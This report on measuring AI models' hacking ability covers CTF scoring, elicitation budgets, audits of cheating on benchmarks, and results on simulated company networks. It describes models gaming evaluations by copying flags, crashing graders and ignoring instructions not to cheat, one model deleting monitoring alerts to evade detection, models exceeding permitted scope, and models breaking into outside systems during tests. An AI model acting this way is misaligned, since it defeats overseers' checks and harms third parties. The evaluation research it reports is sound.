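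Irregular has proposed choosing a budget by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If ten attempts cost $10 each and one succeeds, the cost per success is $100. This cost is high when the budget is very small, because the model hardly ever succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra turns mostly prolong attempts that were going to fail anyway. A criminal with many possible targets would want a budget near the one with the lowest cost per success. Someone after one valuable target might pay far more, so testers also need results at much larger budgets.

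The score that matters for safeguards is the one a skilled, well-funded attacker could reach while the model is available. Testers can only estimate it, partly because people keep building better harnesses after a model's release. A reasonable minimum is to match the best public harness, raise the budget until the score levels off, and leave a margin for later improvements. Low-budget results are still useful because they show what attackers can do cheaply and easily.

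A high score in a weak test is informative because a better test would probably find at least as much ability, but a low score is much less informative. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model is dangerous, and that a harmless model would get a low score 95% of the time. With good elicitation, a dangerous model would get a low score only 10% of the time, so a low score cuts the chance of danger from 30% to about 4%. With weak elicitation, a dangerous model might get a low score 70% of the time, so the same score cuts the chance only to 24%. The two results could look identical in a system card.

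Irregular's November results may have understated what GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could do. Irregular concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, but it had not made full use of the feature that OpenAI considered a main cause of the model's improvement. OpenAI's internal safety advisers agreed that the model was below High, but recommended that OpenAI keep making sure outside testers could draw out its models' full abilities.

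## Whether a captured flag proves that the model hacked anything

A high CTF score is evidence of hacking ability only if the model earned it by hacking. The scoring program checks only the flag, so a model that copies the flag from a website scores the same as one that breaks into the server.

### Five ways to get a flag

In the library puzzle, the author intended contestants to steal a staff password and then exploit a second flaw. The table compares this route with four others.

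| Route to the flag | Example in the library puzzle | What would carry over to a new target |
|---|---|---|
| Intended exploit | The model steals the password and exploits the librarians' tool | The ability to find and combine similar flaws |
| Unintended weakness | The model finds a forgotten login page that the author never noticed | Much the same ability, though perhaps not the skill the author wanted to test |
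| Known solution | The model remembers or downloads another contestant's write-up | The method, but only on targets with the same flaws |
| Exposed flag | The tester left the flag in a file on the model's own machine | Very little, apart from a habit of searching for carelessly stored secrets |
| Guess | The model tries "flag{silence-please}" | Nothing |

A captured flag is hardest to judge when the challenge has a published solution. A model that reads the write-up and repeats the attack has shown a skill that a criminal could use against unpatched software. Copying the flag from the write-up doesn't show that skill, because a real target has no published flag to copy.

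Guessing hardly matters in practice. CAISI found that every model it checked had tried to guess flags on Cybench, and that none had succeeded.

Hamin and Edelman, who work at CAISI, divide cheating into solution contamination, where the model gets hold of the answer, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. They found grader gaming in at least 4.8% of CAISI's logs from its own version of CVE-Bench, where some models crashed the target server by overloading it instead of exploiting the intended flaw. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's gain on CVE-Bench could include false successes of this kind. The benchmark's developers have since closed several loopholes, but OpenAI's November card lists version 1.0, which may predate the fixes.

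### Dreadnode's audit of 1,518 attempts

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured how much cheating inflates CTF scores. They work at Dreadnode, a company that builds AI security tools. They gave 22 models the 23 medium-difficulty challenges in Cybench, along with tools for searching the web and reading pages. Each model attempted each challenge once under each of three prompts:

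- The baseline prompt said nothing about cheating.
- The standard prompt told the model to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the flag or a solution.
- The severe prompt listed prohibited actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure.

An AI judge read all 1,518 transcripts, and a program searched them for suspicious commands. The judge then reconsidered the cases where the two disagreed, and a human reviewer settled the rest.

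| Prompt | Passes | Passes with cheating | Pass rate | Solve rate (passes without cheating) | Attempts with any cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 210 | 78 | 41.5% | 26.1% | 33.0% |
| Standard | 204 | 30 | 42.2% | 36.0% | 18.6% |
| Severe | 185 | 11 | 36.6% | 34.4% | 8.5% |

Under the baseline prompt, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. GPT-5.4 passed ten challenges, but only two of them without cheating.

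The baseline solve rate of 26.1% understates what the models could do, however. With the standard prompt, which told them not to cheat, they solved 36.0% of the challenges without cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 went from eight clean solves to 20, and GPT-5.4 went from two to nine, so the models had evidently taken shortcuts on many challenges they could solve. The standard results exclude Grok 4.20, which ended most of its attempts without doing anything. The other 21 models had a baseline pass rate of 42.4%, about six percentage points above their solve rate with the standard prompt. This six-point gap is a better estimate of the inflation than the 15-point gap between the baseline pass rate and solve rate.

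Some of the 78 suspect passes may also have been genuine. Kouremetis and colleagues counted an attempt as cheating if the model searched for the challenge or the competition by name, even if it found nothing useful. The baseline prompt didn't forbid searching, so "cheating" here means a pass is poor evidence of skill, not that the model broke a rule.

Even under the severe prompt, eight models got at least one flag by cheating. Web cheating fell from 161 attempts to 25, but attempts that involved searching the test machine for the answer rose from 15 to 20. A tester who wants valid scores therefore has to secure the environment as well as forbid cheating.

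### Why earlier audits found less cheating

Hamin and Edelman found successful cheating in 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs, which they called a lower bound. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, found it in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%. Because these percentages have different denominators, Dreadnode's results need a separate comparison with each. Its 78 suspect passes were 15.4% of all its baseline attempts, about 50 times CAISI's rate, and 37.1% of its successful attempts, about 11 times the rate Stein and colleagues found.

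Several differences between the studies probably contributed to the gap:

- Dreadnode gave its models a search engine, while the models in CAISI's logs found write-ups with ordinary programming tools.
- CAISI looked for solutions that the model had actually found online, while Dreadnode also counted fruitless searches.
- Dreadnode used only medium-difficulty challenges. CAISI used all 40, including easy ones that a model may solve before it searches for anything.
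- CAISI's logs mostly came from older models, and only GPT-5 and o3 had successfully used online solutions.

The wording of the prompt also affects how often models cheat. Dreadnode's standard prompt cut the share of passes that involved cheating from 37.1% to 14.7%, and Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other testers' default instructions may already discourage cheating. No study has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

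UK AISI, a third group of testers, found rates between these extremes. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked for cheating on its hacking tasks tried to cheat, even though each task came with rules. According to The Decoder, Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat least often, in 7.8% of its attempts at the tasks, and GPT-5.4 most often, in 14.1%. UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability scores, and knows of no successful cheating in the results it has reported. Asking the model is a poor substitute for this review, because models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

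### Flags that the test gives away

Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, looked for evidence of an attack instead of evidence of cheating. Their auditing system, CTF-ABACUS, reconstructs an attempt step by step, finds where the flag first appeared and checks whether the model had attacked the target before then. They applied it to 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges from four public benchmarks. The models recovered 1,056 flags:

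| How the model got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out an attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked it out by reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Found it exposed | 151 | 14.3% |
| Remembered it or looked it up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Other or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The 115 flags that models worked out by reasoning are mostly legitimate, since a model can sometimes decode a message without running any code. About 16% of the flags were captured with neither an attack nor valid reasoning. On Cybench alone, the share was 31%, close to Dreadnode's 37.1%.

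The similar figures in the two studies reflect different shortcuts. Nearly all the cheating in Dreadnode's baseline involved the web, while most of the unsupported flags in Milner and colleagues' study had been left exposed. The way a tester sets up a challenge therefore affects which shortcuts a model takes, and the effect can differ between models. In 40% of the 196 challenges where at least one model recovered a flag, an executed attack supported some of the recoveries but not others.

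These audits involve judgement, because on a simple challenge, reading a file may be either the intended solution or a shortcut. Milner and colleagues say that even a human reviewer can't always tell which. When security researchers rechecked a sample of 92 attempts without seeing the system's verdicts, they agreed with 93.5% of the solves it had classified as genuine and 86.7% of the cases where it had found no attack. A quick keyword search was much less reliable. It flagged 28% of the supported solves and 29% of the unsupported ones, so it was almost useless for telling them apart.

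### Remembered solutions

A model may reproduce a solution from its training data. In one of Milner and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it was supposed to examine. Its output described the challenge as "well-known" and gave the correct flag anyway.

Only nine of the 1,056 flags clearly came from memory like this, but memory can help in ways that are harder to detect. A model that has seen a write-up may know which of ten approaches will work and then carry out the attack itself. Auditors would count this as a genuine solve, even though the model didn't have to search for the right approach, which is often what makes a new target hard.

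Testing models on new challenges keeps them from relying on memorized solutions. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested three older models on live competitions, whose solutions weren't yet public. The models solved 6.3% of the live challenges, compared with 14.4% of those in an established public benchmark. Memorization may explain some of the gap, but the live challenges may also have been harder.

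Lee and colleagues tried to isolate the effect by telling two of the models not to use any "pre-trained knowledge" of the public challenges. Solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, a relative drop of 29%. If the two sets of results are independent, the drop is 3.9 ± 4.7 percentage points, so it could be due to chance. The instruction may also have discouraged the models from using general expertise.

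The effect of web access was clearer. When Lee and colleagues added a search tool, the success rate on the public benchmark rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. They found 63 cases in which the agent had copied a flag from an outside source. In one, it installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained all the answers.

Published solutions don't account for all of GPT-5's hacking ability, because it did well in the live competitions that Reworr and colleagues entered it in. There is no similar result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

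### Correcting the reported scores

OpenAI's challenges are public, so write-ups of many probably exist, and some may have been in both models' training data. It's less clear whether the models could also look up solutions during the tests. In July 2025, OpenAI focused on results without browsing, but the CTF section of its November card doesn't mention browsing. Even with the browsing tool turned off, a model may be able to reach the internet. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5 downloaded Cybench write-ups with an ordinary command.

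The November card doesn't mention an audit of the CTF solves either. For a biology test in the same card, OpenAI blocked certain websites, used a classifier to flag cheating and reviewed every flagged attempt by hand. OpenAI may have checked the CTFs too without saying so. Kouremetis and colleagues looked for audits of hacking results in the later cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and found none.

Without an audit, we can only estimate how invalid solves might have changed the jump. If a share *v* of a model's solves is invalid, its corrected score is the reported score times (1 − *v*). The table uses rates from the two studies for *v*, although neither study tested these two models.

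| Invalid solves, GPT-5 | Invalid solves, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Corrected scores | Difference | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 27% to 76% | 49 points | 8.6 |
| 16.2% | 16.2% | 23% to 64% | 41 points | 6.0 |
| 37.1% | 37.1% | 17% to 48% | 31 points | 4.5 |
| None | 37.1% | 27% to 48% | 21 points | 2.5 |
| None | 64.5% | 27% to 27% | 0 points | 1.0 |

If both models have the same share of invalid solves, the newer model's score is still 2.8 times GPT-5's, but the gains in percentage points and in odds shrink. If only the newer model's score is inflated, the jump shrinks much faster. In the fourth row, the gain on 30 challenges would be 21 ± 24 points, which could be luck.

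If all of GPT-5's solves were valid, 64.5% of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's would have to be invalid to explain the whole gain. A share this high is possible, since three of the 22 models Dreadnode tested exceeded it under the baseline prompt. But some of GPT-5's solves were probably invalid too, because CAISI caught it using online solutions on Cybench three times, more than any other model CAISI checked. If 16.2% of GPT-5's solves were invalid, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's share would have to be 70%. Neither Dreadnode nor UK AISI found a clear relationship between capability and cheating, so there is also no general reason to expect a more capable model to cheat more.

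Pass@12 complicates the correction because a challenge gets credit if any one of 12 attempts succeeds. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a challenge honestly on each attempt and a 5% chance of getting the flag by a shortcut. A third of its successes are then invalid, but removing them lowers its pass@12 by only a sixth, from 86% to 72%. If the model can't solve the challenge honestly, the same 5% chance of a shortcut would give it a pass@12 of 46% when the correct score is zero. OpenAI could resolve this by auditing its 16 attempts at each challenge and calculating pass@12 with only the valid solves counted as successes.

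Tests without published solutions give mixed, indirect evidence. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did no better than GPT-5 on Irregular's private challenges. You would expect this if the newer model had simply memorised more public solutions, though Irregular's limited use of compaction could also explain it. But on simulated networks that OpenAI built itself, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed all four of the scenarios that GPT-5 had failed. Memorised write-ups probably don't explain that gain, although longer attempts may have contributed.

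Invalid solves could therefore account for a substantial part of the jump, but probably not for all of it.

### When an unintended solution shows real skill

Removing every unintended solution can also make a model look less dangerous than it is, because an attacker can exploit weaknesses that the system's designer didn't expect anyone to use.

OpenAI described two examples from its tests of GPT-5.3-Codex on simulated networks. In the first, the model had to reach a flag without setting off too many alarms. It set off too many, and the system stopped it from finishing. The model then found a secret that OpenAI had accidentally left in a log, used it to get into the monitoring system, deleted the alerts and retrieved the flag. In the second, the model was supposed to recover a password by finding a flaw in the server's encryption. Instead, it found the password in data being sent to a logging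 service.

OpenAI called both solutions "realistic but unintended tradecraft". Real organisations also leave passwords in logs, so the ability to spot and use them would carry over to other targets.

After OpenAI fixed the two weaknesses, the model found the intended flaw in the encryption scenario, so its earlier shortcut hadn't hidden a lack of skill. In the alarm scenario, it kept trying to interfere with the logging but never succeeded. Its earlier solution to that scenario had shown a real ability to exploit a leaked secret, but counting it as evidence that the model could avoid detection would have overrated the model.

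Testers can handle such cases by reporting two results, one for the skill the challenge was meant to measure and another for any other weakness the model exploited. The transcript of an invalid solve may also show worrying behavior that a scoring program would not record if it only checked the flag. When UK AISI accidentally set a model an impossible task, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's testing systems. OpenAI reported that in a UK AISI exercise that began in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and another company's models sometimes went beyond the permitted scope.

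## From solving one puzzle to carrying out a whole intrusion

A model that solves a CTF legitimately has broken into one small target that someone prepared for it. A criminal who wants a company's customer records also has to pick the company, get from the first machine to the one holding the records, and leave before anyone intervenes. Security specialists divide this work into slightly different stages. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) uses seven steps, and the table below uses eight.

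| Stage | What the attacker does | Whether a typical CTF tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Decides which organisation is worth attacking | No, the instructions name the target |
| Reconnaissance | Finds out which machines and software the target runs | Partly, on one small system |
| Preparing tools | Writes or adapts code for the attack | Partly, but the code needn't get past antivirus software |
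| Getting in | Uses a flaw or a stolen password to gain a foothold | Yes |
| Gaining privileges | Goes from an ordinary account to an administrator's | Often |
| Moving through the network | Uses one machine to reach others | Rarely |
| Staying in | Keeps access and avoids notice | Rarely |
| Reaching the goal | Copies data, or locks or damages systems | Only in the form of reading the flag |

The library puzzle includes several of these stages, but they all take place on one server. Someone stealing borrowers' records from a real library might have to get from the website to a separate database, and would find no note explaining where it was.

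### What a CTF leaves out

Unlike a CTF contestant, an attacker looking at 500 companies doesn't know which are vulnerable and has to judge when to give up on one and try the next.

Real networks are also full of things that have nothing to do with the attack, such as old printers, abandoned projects and the accounts of people who left years ago. A model can waste much of its token budget on them, but an attacker may also find a password in one of the abandoned projects.

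*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) says the institute moved from public CTFs to its own ranges partly because CTFs represent defensive monitoring poorly. Attackers have to avoid attention because a security team can lock them out halfway through an intrusion, but most CTFs don't reward stealth. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) observed in March 2026 that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out the following month, so that observation may already be out of date.

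A CTF score is also a poor measure of how consistently a model succeeds. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of the 11 scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a test of longer attacks. But its average success rate on that benchmark was only 27%, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Pass@12 counts a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, so it doesn't show this unreliability, which matters more as an attack gets longer.

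### The arithmetic of a long chain

If an intrusion has n steps, and the attacker has the same independent chance p of completing each one, the chance of completing them all is p^n. UK AISI's simulated company network, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps. Over a chain of that length, small differences in reliability have a large effect:

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
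|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 99% makes a full intrusion 21 times as likely if it takes 32 steps and every one must succeed, though the same rise would look like a modest gain on a puzzle test.

Retries can have the same effect without any gain in skill. If a model succeeds on 90% of tries and gets two independent tries at each step, it fails a step 1% of the time. Its chance of completing the chain rises from 3% to 72%. With three tries, the chance would be 97%.

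This assumes that nobody notices the failed tries. Suppose the model can retry as often as it likes, but after each failure there is a probability d that defenders notice and shut the attack down. Its chance of getting through a step is then p / (p + (1 − p)d). For a model that succeeds on 90% of tries, the results over 32 steps are:

| Chance that a failed try ends the attack | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
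|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 70% |
| 20% | 49% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 3% |

The model is equally skilled in every row. Its success rate on a network without defenders is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on a defended one, unless the tester also knows how often it made mistakes that defenders would have noticed.

Retries don't help if the model lacks a skill that one of the steps requires. A model that always succeeds at 31 steps and never at the last has an average success rate of 97% per step. Multiplying that rate across all 32 steps gives a 36% chance of completing the chain, but the true chance is zero.

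A model can get around such an obstacle by taking another route. A forgotten password might let it skip ten of the 32 steps, which at 90% per step would raise its chance of success from 3% to 10%. If a network had 20 separate routes, each with 32 steps, the chance that at least one would work would be about 50%, so defenders have to close all of them.

A puzzle score can therefore overstate or understate a model's ability to carry out an intrusion. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 76% were its success rate per step, the formula would give it a chance of about 1 in 6,500 of completing 32 steps. This is far too pessimistic, because many steps in an intrusion, such as listing the files that a stolen account can open, are much easier than a professional CTF challenge. But the 76% could also be too optimistic, because the test allows 12 attempts and doesn't measure whether the model can link its successes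 together.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well on individual tasks but fail when they must sequence them or recover from their own errors. Irregular argues that testing tasks separately hides these failures and so underestimates operational risk. But hiding the failures would seem to make testers overestimate the risk, because a model would look better at whole attacks than it is.

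### Exploits for real software

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests a single stage of an intrusion, but on real software. Of its 898 known vulnerabilities, 520 come from ordinary programs and software libraries, 185 from Chrome's V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to build an exploit that runs its own commands on the target and reads a protected flag. An AI judge checks whether the model used the assigned flaw.

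Wang and colleagues first ran the tests with common protections switched off, such as the random placement of a program's data in memory. They then switched the protections on and retested each model on the cases it had solved.

| Model | Flags captured | Captured through the assigned flaw | Still solved with protections on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
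| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17% of the total, or about 27% if only 65% of the vulnerabilities allow this kind of attack. The protections stopped most of the exploits but widened the gap between models. Mythos Preview solved about three times as many cases as GPT-5.4 without the protections and 15 times as many with them. A test on unprotected targets can therefore make two models look closer than they would be against a well-maintained system.

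GPT-5.5 captured 90 of its flags through a flaw other than the assigned one. Usually a model found a more useful flaw nearby, but sometimes it concluded that the assigned one was unusable and looked for another. Wang and colleagues don't count these as successes, though a real attacker would. In July 2026, OpenAI models attempting ExploitGym went further and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Decipher, *Inside ExploitGym*, 2026).

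Wang and colleagues gave two models a six-hour limit, and the extra time helped only one of them. Mythos Preview kept finding new exploits well after the two-hour mark, while Claude Opus 4.6 had found almost all of its 15 or so within 30 minutes.

### Partial credit for whole machines

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) covers more stages of an intrusion, but on easier targets. Its benchmark, DeepRed, has ten CTFs, each running on a complete virtual machine. A contestant typically breaks in through a website or another service, gets an ordinary account, and then has to gain full control. The researchers used published solutions to divide each challenge into checkpoints, such as recovering a password or gaining a first foothold. A model earns credit for every checkpoint it reaches.

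GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model for which OpenAI reported 76%, did best of the ten models tested on DeepRed but reached only 35% of the checkpoints on average. The runner-up reached 22% and the weakest model 5%. The challenges were of low to moderate difficulty, yet no model captured the final flag on any of them in preliminary testing. If DeepRed had given credit only for final flags, those tests would have shown no difference between the models.

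The testing conditions probably explain part of the contrast with OpenAI's result. DeepRed stopped every attempt after 60 steps, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used 57 on average, so it must often have reached the limit. All the models also used the same simple harness. Other AI models could have scored higher than 35%, but Al-Kaswan and colleagues left out the most expensive ones to save money.

The step limit explains only some of the failures. The models made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then tended to get lost. Some repeated commands that had already failed, or started again from the beginning. Others got access to an ordinary account and searched for the flag without trying to gain administrator privileges. The models could mostly use the tools, but had more trouble keeping track of what they had learned and changing a plan that wasn't working.

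### The Last Ones

The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four separate parts of a company network. The model starts with access to the network and has to take it over completely. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million increased Claude Opus 4.6's average from 9.8 steps to 16. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 with the larger budget. UK AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts.

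The fourth and fifth columns of the table compare the chain formula with these results. The fourth gives the success rate per step that would produce each average if all the steps were equally hard and a run ended at the first failure. The fifth gives the share of runs that would then reach the end.

| Model | Token budget | Average steps | Implied success per step | Implied full completions | Actual full completions |
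|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | 63% | Almost none | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | 91% | 5% | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | 95.3% | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 22 | 97.6% | 46% | 3 of 10 |

Both models with the larger budget finished less often than the formula implies. Ten runs are too few to rule out bad luck, but a more likely explanation is that the later steps are harder. Before Mythos Preview, the best single run had completed 22 of the 32 steps. UK AISI estimated that those 22 steps would take an expert about 6 hours, out of the 14 it then estimated for the whole range. An expert would therefore need, on average, about 16 minutes for each of those steps and 48 minutes for each of the last ten.

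GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish, in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A later post by UK AISI reports 3 of 10 successful attempts for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version got stuck in the office-computing part of the simulation, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

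Both ranges were easy targets in important ways. UK AISI had planted weaknesses for the models to find, nobody was defending the networks, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

A real attack may also need far fewer steps. UK AISI describes a model that found a five-step attack in a real cloud setup for less than £150 in tokens. The attack would have let an ordinary user reach other users' data, and UK AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. A model with a 90% chance of completing each step would complete all five 59% of the time, so a model that would almost never finish The Last Ones could still be dangerous on a network that can be compromised in a few steps.

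### Zero Energy

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on Zero Energy, a much harder range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Nobody planted a route to the goal, so the models had to find one.

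*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test network with separate corporate, management and research parts. Its defences include a dedicated computer for administrators' work, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches individual machines for attacks. Each model started on an attacker's machine with access to the network but no account on the company's systems. It had to gain administrative control of the research part by recovering a scrambled copy of the administrator's password. UK AISI gave the models this goal and no further guidance.

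| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some news coverage, by comparing those five hours with UK AISI's five months, compared attacking a network with building one. The median is also a better guide than the fastest run to what an attacker could expect.

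Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability under these conditions. A model with a true success rate of 78% would do that only about one time in 20, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate is probably higher. To finish a chain of 32 equally hard steps 78% of the time, a model would have to complete each step more than 99% of the time, counting retries and alternative routes.

According to UK AISI, the two Astra models also formed hypotheses about the defended systems, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. No earlier model had done this in AISI's ranges. Earlier puzzles and ranges couldn't show as clearly whether a model could find an attack route that nobody had prepared.

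Several of the test's conditions made the attack easier:

- UK AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so the results describe what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer can get them to do.
- Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alarms and respond. A median run of more than 15 hours would have given such a team a lot of time to step in.
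- A misconfigured router gave the models an unintended foothold. They could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, though they still had no passwords.
- UK AISI had to turn off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

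The router fault makes the results poor evidence of whether the models could have got in from outside the network. UK AISI plans to test that separately in the next version, which will have one starting point outside the network and another inside it. The test also couldn't show whether the models would have been detected.

Other conditions made the attack harder or had mixed effects. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, which meant less to search through but also fewer ways in. UK AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because a better harness, a bigger budget or a human partner could improve it. That is true for this network, but the models might do worse on one with defenders.

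### Whether CTF scores predicted these results

In spring 2026, CTF scores ranked models in roughly the same order as ExploitGym and The Last Ones did. On UK AISI's expert-level puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. The top two were also the two best models on ExploitGym and the first two to finish The Last Ones. GPT-5.4 didn't finish The Last Ones in any of its ten attempts.

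The gap between two models was sometimes about as large on ExploitGym as on the puzzles. GPT-5.5's odds of solving an expert puzzle were 2.3 times GPT-5.4's, and its odds on ExploitGym were 2.4 times as high. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were less than four points apart on the puzzles, while GPT-5.4's odds on ExploitGym were about eight times Opus 4.7's. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 often stopped early because it judged the flaw unusable, so persistence may explain more of that gap than skill does.

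The two harder tests also ranked GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 differently. GPT-5.4 exploited 54 vulnerabilities on ExploitGym, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 got further on The Last Ones, so no single puzzle score could have predicted both rankings.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares puzzles and ranges more directly, using models that anyone can download. GLM-5.2 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 on puzzles, but on the range The Last Ones it got only as far as the older Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5 on puzzles but fell below the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range. Both models were therefore worse at carrying out a long attack than their puzzle scores suggested. UK AISI treats this as weaker evidence than its puzzle results because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell whether the models stalled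 because they lacked a hacking skill or because they couldn't keep a long plan going.

Later in the year, puzzles stopped being useful for comparing the leading models. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 of Irregular's puzzles at least once and GPT-6 Astra solved 20, but Astra did better on two other tests. Its average success rate on CyScenarioBench was 59%, compared with Sol's 27%. On the hard challenges in FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, its success rate was 39%, compared with 17%. These two tests predicted which model would do better on Zero Energy, where Astra solved every completed run and Sol solved none.

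CTF scores were less useful for predicting when a model would first complete a range. OpenAI reported the 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. UK AISI ran a GPT-5.1 Codex model, the same one or a close relative, on The Last Ones, and it never finished. GPT-5.4 reached about 88% on OpenAI's CTFs in March 2026 and didn't complete the range either. The first completions came in April, the same month GPT-5.5 saturated OpenAI's test. The CTF scores gave about five months' warning that models were becoming much better at hacking, but no particular score marked the point at which they could complete the range.

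The date of the Zero Energy test is a poor guide to when the ability appeared, because a model solved the range the first time UK AISI used it. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July and failed, while GPT-6 Astra's system card appeared in September. If the range had been ready in July, UK AISI might have seen the same result then.

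## From capability to risk

A model that can take over a test network does no harm until someone turns it on a real one, or until it attacks one on its own. Risk here means expected harm, which is the harm from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. For a year of hacking, a simple version is

expected harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

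A more capable model can raise any of the four terms, but by how much depends on conditions that no CTF measures:

- Access determines who can use the model. Far more criminals can get hold of a model that anyone can download than one that a company offers only to vetted customers.
- Attackers' aims matter because a model that is superb at browser exploits adds little for a fraudster who sends fake invoices.
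- Something already limits each attacker, such as a lack of skill, time or people to launder the money. A model raises the risk most if it relaxes that limit.
- Exposure is how many valuable targets run outdated or badly configured systems.
- Defenders also improve, and they can use the same models to find and fix flaws first.

The NCSC, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally, but highly likely to let them work faster, more efficiently and at a larger scale.

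Very different dangers can have the same expected harm. Ten thefts a year that cost £100,000 each and a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a £1 billion blackout both have an expected harm of £1 million a year. A model that helps thieves may not make the blackout more likely.

### A threefold gain in the wrong place

Suppose a ransomware group, which locks up its victims' files and demands payment, has 1,000 working hours a month. For each victim, its members spend 2 hours getting in, 90 hours exploring the network and copying data, and 8 hours negotiating. At 100 hours per victim, they can attack ten victims a month. If the average victim loses £200,000, the group does £2 million of harm a month.

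| What AI speeds up | Hours per victim | Victims a month | Monthly harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 10 | £2 million |
| Getting in, threefold | 98.7 | 10.1 | £2.03 million |
| Exploring the network, twofold | 55 | 18.2 | £3.64 million |

The threefold gain raises the harm by 1.4%, and the twofold gain raises it by 82%. If a step takes a share s of the time and a model makes it f times as fast, the number of victims is multiplied by 1 / (1 − s + s/f). Getting in takes 2% of this group's time, so even a model that did it instantly would raise the harm by only 2%.

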